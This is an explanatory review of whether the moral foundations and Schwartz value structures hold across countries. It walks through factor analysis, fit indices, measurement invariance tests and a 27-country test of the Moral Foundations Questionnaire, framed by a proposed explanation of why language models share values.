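# Cross-cultural robustness of the moral foundations and Schwartz value structures

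## Moral foundations, basic values and the idea of a shared human structure

Some cross-cultural psychologists have proposed that human values share one structure, in which the same values tend to go together and the same values tend to conflict in every society. Two theories make this idea testable. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, traces moral judgment to a few separate concerns, including care and fairness. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, published in 1992, arranges ten broad life goals in a circle, with compatible goals next to each other and conflicting goals on opposite sides.

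The idea of a shared human structure has recently also been used to explain why language models, the programs behind chatbots, tend to express similar values even though competing developers build them. Under this proposal, called the inheritance explanation, human values have the same structure everywhere, and every model picked up that structure by learning from human writing. How much this can explain depends on what exactly humans share, and the two theories give rather different accounts of that.

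### Moral foundations theory

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, thought that morality came down to one principle, justice, and that children in every culture develop towards it. Carol Gilligan replied that care was a second principle, which could not be derived from justice. From his research in Bhubaneswar, India, the anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that psychologists had studied only the moral concerns most developed in secular Western societies, and that people elsewhere also moralise duty to the community and the protection of something divine in each person. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) present their theory as an attempt to join this kind of anthropology to evolutionary psychology.

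Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, drew up the first list of moral foundations from five existing works rather than a survey. Two of the works covered what is universal in human societies, two covered what varies, and one covered the building blocks of morality in other primates. Haidt and Joseph noted the kinds of social situation to which people or chimpanzees react with clear approval or disapproval, and counted how many of the works mentioned each kind. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity as a fourth because many traditional codes regulate food, sex and the handling of corpses, and disgust probably evolved to keep people away from disease. They mentioned loyalty only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth, although later accounts (including the 2013 chapter) credit the 2004 essay with all five.

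One of the five works was a 1990 paper by Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky. The two theories are therefore not fully independent, so agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than it would be otherwise.

The standard list came to have five foundations. For each one, Graham and colleagues propose a problem that human ancestors long faced, the signals that originally triggered a response to it, and some things that trigger that response today. Their chapter uses "sanctity" for the foundation usually called "purity".

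| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Original triggers | Current triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations |
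| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, sick people | Immigration, sexual conduct |

On this view, the foundations are innate in the sense that the mind has some organisation before experience, which culture then revises. Graham and colleagues compare a girl in a traditional Hindu household, who often has to bow to elders and guests, with a girl in a secular American one. Both start with the same readiness to notice rank. The Hindu girl practises it constantly and grows up with a fine sense of when to show deference, while the American girl gets no such practice and may well end up with anti-authoritarian values.

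Moral foundations theory is hard to refute with data from a single country. It allows a society to let a foundation decay, so weak concern for authority in one place is not evidence against it. Graham and colleagues accept that nobody can identify the foundations from one culture, but they say that data from a few dozen societies would reveal them. They also expect their list to change. They would give up the theory if its general claims failed: that the moral mind has an innate first draft, that culture revises it, that intuition comes before reasoning, and that there is more than one foundation. A failure of the five-part list would not refute those claims, but it would matter much more to anyone who needs one specific structure common to all humans.

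Critics had complained that the list was arbitrary, and in reply Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation:

- People condemn others for violations even when they have no stake in the matter, as they do when they gossip about cheats.
- Violations set off a fast, automatic emotional reaction.
- The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not appear in every one.
- There is evidence of innate preparedness, for instance in other primates or in very young children.
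- There is an evolutionary model of how the concern could have arisen.

They acknowledged that the evidence of innate preparedness was patchy. They could cite infant studies for care, fairness and loyalty but none for authority, and they knew of no evidence for purity from infants or other primates. They think fairness meets all the criteria extremely well, but other researchers had disputed the laboratory evidence for it from primates.

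A more basic gap is that the criteria apply to each foundation separately and don't cover how the foundations relate to one another. Loyalty and authority could each meet all five criteria and still be so closely linked in people's minds that no questionnaire could tell them apart. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the chapter, had suggested in 2009 that the two might belong to a single foundation, a concern with putting the group before oneself.

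The best-known claim about how the foundations relate is that they fall into two groups. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) describe care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Several teams have replicated this finding. The labels do not always fit well. For example, many purity rules concern only a person's own body and thoughts, and it is not obvious what group they bind.

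Researchers have mostly measured the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1), which has 30 items in its full form and 20 in its short form. It has two parts. In the "relevance" part, respondents rate how much various considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the "judgment" part, they agree or disagree with moral statements. One purity item is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

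A major source of the data behind MFQ-1 was yourmorals.org, a Western academic website, and the first comparison of Eastern and Western respondents used only visitors to that site who answered in English. Psychologists draw most of their samples from societies they call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and findings from these societies may not hold elsewhere. Much of the early support for the questionnaire came from people in such societies, yet Graham and colleagues, who designed it, call them arguably the worst places to look for moral foundations, because they have narrowed morality to leave individuals free to pursue their own projects.

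### Schwartz's basic values

Schwartz's theory is broader, covering pleasure, ambition and novelty as well as morality. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, define a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. To identify values that people in every society would recognise, Schwartz started from three requirements he believed all humans face: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups.

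Schwartz's overview, *Basic Human Values*, derives conformity from the demands of interaction and group survival, since people cannot deal smoothly with each other, and groups cannot last, unless individuals restrain impulses that would hurt others. It derives self-direction from the individual's need for mastery and for some independence in dealing with other people. The full set of ten values falls into four "higher-order" groups.

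| Higher-order value | Basic values | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and welfare for all people and for nature |
| | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion |
| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms |
| | Security | Safety and stability of self and society |
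| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |

No one can prove that Schwartz's list of ten basic values is complete, but he did look for gaps. Researchers in 18 countries added items for locally important values they thought the survey had missed. The added items correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh value emerged. This is decent evidence, though the local researchers were adding to a survey whose categories already existed.

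Schwartz's theory centers on how acting on one value affects others. Someone who seeks personal success will often get in the way of people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking success also tends to raise one's standing, so achievement is compatible with power. Novelty undermines custom, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle based on these compatibilities and conflicts. Two oppositions run across it, self-transcendence against self-enhancement and openness to change against conservation.

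*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) makes clear that the claim is about the order of values on the circle. The closer two values lie, the more positive, or less negative, their correlation should be. Neighbouring values need not correlate strongly or be equally spaced.

The number of values, ten, matters little to Schwartz's theory. In 1992 he wrote that the circle of values was a continuum and that his divisions of it were arbitrary, and he and his colleagues later compared it to the colour circle. They could therefore divide the same circle into 19 narrower values without abandoning the theory. Haidt and Joseph compared moral foundations to taste receptors, of which the tongue has a small, fixed number of kinds. If that comparison holds, it matters a good deal whether there are five foundations or some other number.

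Schwartz first measured values with a survey in which people rated abstract words such as "equality" or "pleasure". He then developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for children, the elderly and people without Western-style schooling, who might find abstract ratings hard. Respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how similar each person is to them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait for self-direction begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." The European Social Survey, a large study of attitudes across Europe, uses a 21-item version, the PVQ-21.

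### Lists, structures and priorities

The claim that human values are universal could mean that people everywhere recognise the same values, that those values relate to one another in the same way everywhere (a claim about structure), or that people everywhere rank them alike (a claim about priorities). Two populations that recognise the same values can still differ in structure, priorities or both.

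A numerical example with invented ratings shows the difference between structure and priorities. Suppose three people in each of two countries rate three values from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important).

| | Tradition | Conformity | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, first person | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Country A, second person | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Country A, third person | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Country A, average | 4 | 4 | 3 |
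| Country B, first person | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Country B, second person | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Country B, third person | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Country B, average | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Two countries can have opposite value priorities but an identical value structure. Suppose people in country A on average put tradition and conformity first, while people in country B put stimulation first. In both countries, anyone who rates tradition higher than their compatriots do also rates conformity higher and stimulation lower, so tradition correlates at +1 with conformity and at −1 with stimulation. (Real correlations are much weaker.) The structures can match because a correlation depends only on how far each person is from their own country's average. Adding two points to everyone's rating of a value raises the average but doesn't change the correlation.

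The structure can also change while the priorities stay the same. If country A's conformity ratings were reversed, so that they ran 3, 4, 5, their average would still be 4, but their correlation with tradition would flip to −1.

Schwartz thinks that real countries resemble A and B. He reports evidence for the circle from samples in 67 nations, whose members differ substantially in how much importance they give to particular values. But priorities vary less than one might expect. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, averaged the rankings from representative or near-representative samples in 13 nations, then checked the result against samples of school teachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest each time, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. The rankings in 83% of all the samples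 correlated at .80 or more with the average ranking.

That is a striking amount of agreement, but a correlation of .80 across ten values still allows several of them to change rank. Some of the national samples were also narrow. China's consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's of employed white people in the town of Midrand.

Moral foundations theorists, by contrast, expect priorities to differ and find that they do. In *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, an essay for the UK World Values Survey, Atari and Haidt report that people in WEIRD nations endorse loyalty and purity least, and that both matter substantially more in countries such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. They also mapped the relations among the foundations and found two clusters in the American map but only one in the Moroccan map. So the United States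 and Morocco differ in both priorities and structure, unlike the invented countries above.

### The inheritance explanation, step by step

Spelled out, the inheritance explanation is a chain of four claims:

1. Human populations share a common value structure.
2. That structure is present in the text from which language models learn.
3. Models acquire the structure from the text.
4. The structure they acquired accounts for the similarity of their values.

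Each claim could fail while the others hold. People do not contribute equally to the written record, so a structure common to all humans could reach a model in distorted form. If one group of societies wrote most of the text, models could also resemble one another because they all learned that group's values, rather than because of a human universal. A model could also learn to answer sensibly about particular values without learning how they relate to one another.

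Inferring similar values from a shared structure is probably the most delicate step. Like countries A and B, two language models could have the same value structure but opposite priorities. A shared circle or set of foundations is therefore not enough to explain why models from different developers rank values alike, if they do. Possible causes of a similar ranking include the common human ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found and similar choices by developers when they train their models.

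Any test of the chain has to begin with the claim about human populations, because models can't inherit a universal structure that humans don't share. This claim also has by far the most evidence, since people in dozens of countries have filled in these questionnaires. Whether their answers show the same structure is partly a statistical question, but it also depends on meaning, because the same word in two languages, or the same number on a rating scale, may not mean the same thing to different people.

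## How a value structure is tested across countries

Researchers infer how much a person cares about purity or tradition from answers to questionnaire items, so they need a model of how values produce answers before they can compare value structures between countries. Tests of moral foundations theory mostly use the factor model. Researchers have tested Schwartz's theory this way too, and also by turning the correlations among values into a map for each country and comparing the maps.

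### The factor model

A factor is an unobserved trait that researchers infer from items whose answers rise and fall together. The factor model treats each answer as the sum of an intercept, a loading multiplied by the respondent's factor score, and an error:

*y* = *ν* + *λη* + *ε*

The factor score *η* is how much of the trait the respondent has. The intercept *ν* is the expected answer from someone whose factor score is zero. The loading *λ* is how many points the expected answer rises when the factor score rises by one. The error *ε* covers everything else that affects this answer, such as a misread word.

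One MFQ-1 item asks about disgusting but harmless acts, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Suppose its intercept is 3, its loading is 0.8, and factor scores for purity have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected answer is 3 for someone with average concern for purity and 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 for someone one standard deviation above average. If the second person answers 5, the 1.2 difference is error.

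A factor model can't be tested with a single item, because the error term can account for any answer. With several items, the model restricts how they can correlate. If two purity items have standardised loadings of .7 and .6 on the same factor, their correlation should be .7 × .6 = .42. For items with the same loadings on different factors, this product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors, so if the factors correlate at .5, the items should correlate at .7 × .6 × .5 = .21.

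### Confirmatory factor analysis

In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor. Software then estimates the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed correlations between items. The 20-item MFQ-1 yields 190 of these correlations, which a five-factor model must reproduce with 20 loadings and 10 factor correlations. The difference, 160, is the model's degrees of freedom (df). A model with more degrees of freedom can fail to fit the data in more ways.

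Three fit indices describe how well the model does. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between an observed correlation and the reproduced one. The other two use the chi-square statistic (χ²), which grows with both misfit and sample size:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (*N* − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of respondents *N*. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the proportion by which the model reduces the misfit of a null model in which no items correlate. The subscript zero marks the null model.

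Most researchers use the cutoffs from Hu and Bentler (1999), which are CFI above .95, RMSEA below .06 and SRMR below .08. The indices can disagree. Suppose 401 people fill in the 20-item questionnaire, the five-factor model has a χ² of 300 with 160 degrees of freedom, and the null model has a χ² of 1,590 with 190 degrees of freedom. RMSEA is then √(140 / 64,000), or about .047, which passes. CFI is 1 − 140 / 1,400 = .90, which fails. CFI tends to be low for questionnaires whose items correlate only weakly, because the null model then leaves little misfit to remove. Researchers who find a low CFI should therefore check the other indices before rejecting a structure. The cutoffs are also conventions, and a CFI of .94 is not very different from one of .96.

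CFA sometimes produces no usable answer. The software improves its estimates step by step, and it may never settle on a solution, which researchers call a failure to converge. It may also settle on an impossible solution. Suppose the loyalty items correlate with one another at .36, and the authority items do too, which implies loadings of .6 for both sets. If each loyalty item correlates at .42 with each authority item, the model has to get .42 from .6 × .6 × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two factors. That makes *r* about 1.17, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

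An estimated correlation above 1 between loyalty and authority usually means that the model has too many factors. Loyalty items correlate with authority items at least as closely as they do with each other, so the data don't support treating loyalty and authority as separate traits. Chance can also produce an estimate above 1, particularly in small samples where the true correlation is near 1. But chance becomes a poor explanation when this happens in many countries, as it did when psychologists tested the 20-item MFQ-1 in 27 countries.

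### Levels of measurement invariance

A factor model can fit well in two countries and still work differently in each. Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers test it and explains what each level of invariance permits them to compare.

| Level | What is equal across countries | What researchers may compare |
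|---|---|---|
| Configural | The grouping of items into factors | No quantities yet |
| Metric | The grouping and the loadings | Covariances and unstandardised regression slopes, such as how steeply concern for purity rises with age |
| Scalar | The grouping, the loadings and the intercepts | Average factor scores |

Researchers first fit the model in all countries, letting each country have its own loadings and intercepts. If that fits acceptably, they force the loadings to be equal across countries and check how much worse the fit gets, then do the same with the intercepts. A chi-square test of the change is often too strict in large samples. A common rule is to accept each set of equality constraints if the comparative fit index (CFI) drops by no more than about .01.

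Unequal intercepts distort comparisons between countries because a country's average answer to an item is the intercept plus the loading times the country's average factor score. Suppose two countries care equally about purity, but the translation of one item on a purity scale uses a milder word in country B. People there agree with that item more readily whatever their concern for purity, so their average answer is higher even though their average factor score is the same.

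| Item | Loading in both | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Whole scale | | | | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Country B appears to value purity 0.4 points more, but the whole difference comes from one word. The same word can also hide a real difference. If B's average factor score were 0, its answers would average 3.0, 3.2 and 4.6, for a scale score of 3.6, the same as A's.

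Translation is one reason a questionnaire item can behave differently across countries, and local norms are another. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, give the example of "talkative", which can pick up a negative meaning in Portuguese, Samoan or German. They also suggest that in China an item about being helpful and unselfish may partly measure *renqing*, a social requirement to be generous, rather than agreeableness. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) can show that an item behaves differently but not why. Sterner and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, suspect that this is one reason researchers so rarely test for such differences.

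An unequal intercept is fairly harmless to a claim about structure because it shifts everyone's scores in a country by the same amount, which does not change correlations within that country. A questionnaire can therefore fail scalar invariance and still show the same value structure everywhere. Scalar invariance matters for comparing value priorities, such as whether Egyptians care more about purity than Belgians do.

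Even full scalar invariance wouldn't prove that two countries share a value structure, because measurement invariance concerns how items relate to factors, not how factors relate to one another. The loyalty items could have identical loadings and intercepts in two countries, yet loyalty could correlate strongly with authority in one and hardly at all in the other. Testing whether the Schwartz circle is universal, or whether the binding foundations always go together, therefore also requires comparing the correlations between factors.

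### Looser tests for many countries

Loadings and intercepts are rarely exactly equal across 30 or 50 countries. One response is to accept partial invariance, where only two items per factor need equal loadings and intercepts. Another is to allow small differences in every loading and intercept. In the Bayesian version, researchers assume that these differences average zero and are mostly tiny.

The choice between an exact and an approximate test can change whether a questionnaire is judged invariant. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, reanalysed answers to a questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 narrower values from eight countries. The exact test had supported scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values, while the approximate test supported it for all 19. Because both tests used the same answers,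 a report that a questionnaire "is invariant" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

Multigroup alignment, which has nothing to do with AI alignment, suits cases where most items work the same way everywhere and a few do not. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, explain the procedure. It starts from the configural model, with every country's factor average set provisionally to 0 and its variance to 1. These settings are arbitrary. If a country's average becomes *α* and its variance *ψ*, the model fits exactly as well as before, provided that the loadings and intercepts adjust:

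new loading = old loading / √*ψ*

new intercept = old intercept − *α* × new loading

The software then finds the averages and variances that minimize the total difference in loadings and intercepts between countries. Each difference counts as roughly its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total than several medium ones. In the purity example, giving both countries the same average leaves one intercept difference of 1.2, for a total of about 1.1. Setting B's average 0.5 higher leaves differences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, for a total of about 2.3. The software therefore gives both countries the same average, which removes the false gap.

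That works because only one item was faulty. If the translation had inflated items 1 and 2 equally, alignment would have treated the sound third item as the faulty one and reported a difference in purity that didn't exist. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge this risk and suggest, as a rough rule of thumb, that the results are trustworthy if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. Above that, they recommend simulating data to check whether the method recovers the right averages.

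Their own example shows how rough the rule is. They compared 14 countries on 17 civic knowledge questions in two surveys ten years apart. After alignment, 11% of the loadings still differed, as did 33% of the thresholds, which serve as intercepts for right-or-wrong questions. The two figures average 22%, just within the limit, but the thresholds, which matter most for comparing country averages, are well over it. Simulations supported the result in this case. Leitgöb and colleagues give a limit of 20% but add that the percentage isn't really decisive, since alignment can work with half the parameters unequal. It succeeds when the true pattern is also the simplest one available, which researchers working with real data cannot check directly.

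Alignment fits exactly as well as the configural model it starts from. It can make averages comparable, but it can't correct a model that puts items in the wrong groups, so passing the 25% rule isn't evidence that the grouping is right.

Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) lets every item load on every factor, whereas ordinary confirmatory factor analysis usually assigns each item to one factor and fixes its other loadings at zero. ESEM then rotates the solution to make each item's loadings on the unintended factors as small as possible. Boer, Hanke and He (2018), in *On Detecting Systematic Measurement Error in Cross-Cultural Research*, recommend it especially for comparisons of many groups, where models often fit poorly and fail to reach strict invariance.

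ESEM can reveal items that load more strongly on other factors than on their intended one. Atari and colleagues wrote "It makes me happy when people are recognized on their merits" to measure proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. In their ESEM it loaded at .27 on proportionality, .32 on care and .40 on authority. The same analysis of all 36 items reached a CFI of .979, while a multigroup CFA, which held the items to their intended factors in each of 19 countries, reached .896. Part of that gap arises because ESEM lets items load on any factor. A good ESEM fit shows that some six-factor solution describes the answers, but only the loadings show whether it is the one the theory proposed.

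### Matching maps of values

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) uses the correlations among values, rather than factors, to place the values as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. Researchers usually centre each person's ratings before computing the correlations. Ten values have 45 correlations, which seldom fit perfectly into two dimensions. A measure called stress shows how far the distances on the map depart from what the correlations require. Researchers then check whether the values appear around the map in the predicted order.

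This is in some ways a fairer test of the Schwartz circle than CFA. Because the circle is a continuum, two neighbouring values can correlate almost perfectly without contradicting the theory, but a CFA that treats them as separate factors may then produce an impossible estimate. The same estimate is a much more serious problem for moral foundations theory, which proposes distinct foundations.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is also a more lenient test. Researchers often draw the boundaries between regions by hand, and someone who knows the theory can usually draw them so that a stray point still falls in the expected region.

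Maps from two countries need some preparation before anyone can compare them, because only the distances on a map mean anything. Its orientation and size are arbitrary. Procrustes matching deals with this by shifting, rotating, flipping and resizing one map until its points lie as close as possible to the same points on the other. The name comes from a robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. Here are invented map coordinates for the four higher-order values in three countries:

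| Higher-order value | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Openness to change | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Self-enhancement | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Conservation | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

The value maps of countries A and B have the same structure, although no value has the same coordinates in both. Rotating B's map a quarter turn clockwise and halving its size puts every point on its counterpart in A, and the matched coordinates correlate at 1. Country C looks closer to A at first, since two of its values are in exactly the same place. However, self-transcendence and openness have swapped places, so self-transcendence is opposite conservation instead of self-enhancement. No rotation or reflection corrects this, and the best match gives a correlation of only .50.

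The overall figure becomes less sensitive to a single mistake as the number of points grows, so one misplaced value among 10 or 19 may barely lower it, even if the misplacement contradicts the theory. The matching procedure also maximizes agreement, so even two unrelated maps will show some. A sensible check is to shuffle the labels many times and count how often the agreement is at least as high by chance.

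### The dispute over strict invariance

Instruments fail strict tests so often that some researchers have begun to think the tests are at fault. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on personality, values and beliefs across cultures and found no instrument with evidence of full scalar invariance. This means either that nearly every cross-national comparison of averages is unsafe or that the standard is too high.

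The political scientist Christian Welzel takes the second view. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he complained that methodologists judge a measure by its internal coherence, meaning how closely its items are related, and reject measures that correlate strongly with the things they ought to predict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) then argued in *Non-invariance?* that a main source of non-invariance, which shows up as differences in coherence between countries, is arithmetic, because rating scales have a top and a bottom and country averages differ. If nearly everyone in a very religious country gives the highest answer to every question about religion, a factor model has little variation to work with and its loadings differ from those elsewhere, even though the respondents may have understood every question.

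Welzel and his co-authors also hold that a value is the sum of its items rather than a hidden cause of them. Similarly, a price index can measure the cost of living even if the prices of bread and fuel don't rise together. If so, a value's items needn't correlate, and a test that looks for correlations can't show whether they measure the value.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that the case for treating values as sums lacked theoretical support and ignored the drawbacks. They also rejected the claim about the ends of the scale, because models that treat answers as ordered categories rather than exact quantities can allow for answers that pile up at the top. Finally, they objected that checking a measure against outside variables assumes that its scores are comparable.

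Fischer and colleagues (2023) raised a similar objection in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agreed that CFA can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but argued that a biased measure can still show the expected correlations, drawing on simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and World Values Survey data. For instance, if people in some countries tend to agree with any survey statement, scores on many scales will rise there together, and the scales will correlate across countries for a reason unrelated to values. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), arguing that a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration both show non-invariance to be an artefact of differing averages on closed scales.

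The objection about bias seems right but limited. An expected correlation between a country's score and, say, its level of democracy is some evidence that the score is valid, but bias that correlates with wealth or democracy would produce the same result.

Other critics think invariance testing was designed for a purpose that doesn't suit cultural research. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace it to worries about fairness in selecting individuals, where a test should not favour applicants from one group. Researchers who study culture want to know how groups differ, so removing every item that behaves differently may remove the differences they want to study. A commentary on their work, *The mismeasure of comparability*, accepts that invariance alone should not decide whether a comparison goes ahead, but doubts that correlations between country scores and outside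 indices are a sufficient replacement. The personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner (2024) also regard the usual criteria as arbitrary and too strict.

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke (2023) reject the claim that meaningful comparisons need invariance. They argue that when items behave differently across countries, researchers can't tell from the data which items are faulty. Partial invariance and alignment both assume that a few items are bad and the rest are sound, which researchers can rarely test. Dropping items country by country can also mean comparing Poland with Germany on different items than Poland with Austria. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would rather keep every item and impose the same loadings and intercepts in every country, knowing that the model is slightly wrong. They still want evidence that items are equivalent, but from sources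 such as careful translation, and they think researchers need substantive reasons to discard an item.

Most of this argument concerns country averages, and so value priorities rather than structure. The two sides disagree less about structure than they seem to, though they would look for different evidence. Defenders of invariance testing would see good evidence of a shared structure if the same items grouped together in every country, with similar loadings, and the factors then correlated in a similar pattern. Equal intercepts would help but are not necessary.

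Welzel prefers evidence from links with outside variables, but such links can support a measure without showing that countries share a value structure. An index whose items need not correlate could predict democracy very well even if people in each country combined the underlying values differently. The model that Robitzsch and Lüdtke recommend cannot show a shared structure either, because they impose it on every country for the sake of comparison.

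The critics' most useful point about structure is that a factor model's failure in a country should count for less if almost everyone there chose the top answer, because a ceiling effect may have caused it. Researchers can check for this by looking at how the answers are distributed. If people used the whole scale and the model still failed, a ceiling effect doesn't explain the failure.

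## The five-factor moral foundations model outside its original samples

The psychologists who designed the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) published the main evidence for its five-factor structure in 2011. Their respondents were volunteers who visited yourmorals.org out of interest in their own morals. About 80% were American and 87% were white, and a typical respondent had finished college. All answered in English.

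The designers compared models with one to six factors, plus a hierarchical model that put the five foundations under two broader factors. Five correlated factors fitted best. The RMSEA of .046 was within the usual limit of .06. But the CFI was only .824, below the usual minimum of .95, as Zakharin and Bates (2021) point out in *Remapping the foundations of morality*. The designers nevertheless concluded that the model fitted well in 11 world areas (quoted in the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides, *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*). These areas included South Asia, with only 299 respondents, and Latin America, with only 411, but these respondents came from the same website.

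The low CFI is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. For a given questionnaire, sample and number of factors, 1 − CFI is proportional to the square of RMSEA. Among the American respondents, RMSEA was .048 and CFI was .824, so a CFI of .95 would have required an RMSEA of about .048 × √(.05 / .176), or .026. A model that just met the .06 limit for RMSEA would have had a CFI of about .73. The two cutoffs set such different standards because the items correlate weakly with one another. These weak correlations are themselves a concern, though, since items written for the same foundation should measure the same trait.

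The case for five factors also depends on their fitting better than one or two. Most later studies find that they do, but often by a small margin. Zakharin and Bates found that moving from two factors to five raised CFI from .70 to .72 in British data, from .75 to .82 among American online workers, and from .59 to .61 among Chinese students. The five-factor model still fitted badly in all three samples.

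### A test in 27 countries

Two psychologists at the University of Oregon ran the widest early test beyond this population, published online in 2018. They used the Survey of World Views, conducted in 2012 through universities and colleges in 33 countries with about two thirds of the world's population. After excluding countries with fewer than 100 respondents, they had 8,055 people in 27 countries, from 139 in Mexico to 411 in Morocco. The respondents were mostly students, who were paid to take part. They answered the 20-item form of MFQ-1, in English in six countries and in translation in the rest.

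The Oregon researchers fixed their procedure in advance and randomly split the countries into three sets of nine, each spread across the world's regions. If the original model failed in the first set, they would build a revised one from those countries' answers and test it in the second set. They could then revise it again and use the third set as a final check. Testing revisions on new countries guards against a model that fits only the data used to build it.

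The original model failed in all nine countries of the first set. In each, at least one estimated correlation between two factors was above 1, the usual sign that a model has too many factors. The failures were not confined to non-Western countries, since the nine included the United States and Germany as well as India, Kenya and Turkey.

The researchers then pooled the answers from the nine countries, having first standardised them within each country so that differences between national averages could not affect the result. They rotated a five-factor solution to bring it as close as possible to the loadings that the designers had found. By their count, only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended factor. The items sorted themselves like this:

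| Factor | Items that loaded most strongly on it | Question format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotional suffering, treating people differently | Relevance |
| 2 | Fair laws, justice, unfair acts, compassion, cruelty to animals, care for the weak | Both |
| 3 | Love of country, conforming to traditions | Relevance |
| 4 | Children's respect for authority, sex roles, unnatural acts, harmless but disgusting acts, pride in national history, family loyalty | Judgment |
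| 5 | Decency, disgusting acts, betrayal, disrespect for authority | Relevance |

The second factor mixes care with fairness. The fourth contains every judgment item about loyalty, authority or purity, while the relevance items about these foundations are on the third and fifth. So items about these three binding foundations grouped more by question format than by foundation.

For the second set of countries, the researchers let each item load on every factor where its loading had exceeded .3. This revised model gave a usable solution in six of the nine countries. It did not converge in Canada, and in Nepal and Tanzania it again produced a factor correlation above 1. The fit was best in Morocco (CFI = .951) and worst in Spain (CFI = .788).

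The researchers then tested measurement invariance in the six countries where the model ran. CFI was .870 when they held only the grouping of items equal across countries, .819 when they also held the loadings equal, and .621 when they added the intercepts. Under the common rule, CFI should drop by no more than about .01 at each step, but it dropped by about .05 and then .20.

In the third set, the revised model, which was built in a different group of nine countries, ran only in Brazil and Singapore. A version with fewer cross-loadings for one fairness item also ran in Ethiopia, but no CFI in this set exceeded .853. The estimates for England, Japan, Poland and Bangladesh were impossible.

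The researchers listed several reasons for caution:

- Paid students may answer less carefully than people who sought out the questionnaire.
- The survey could not randomise the order of the items, which may have inflated correlations between neighbouring questions.
- The 20-item form has few items per foundation.
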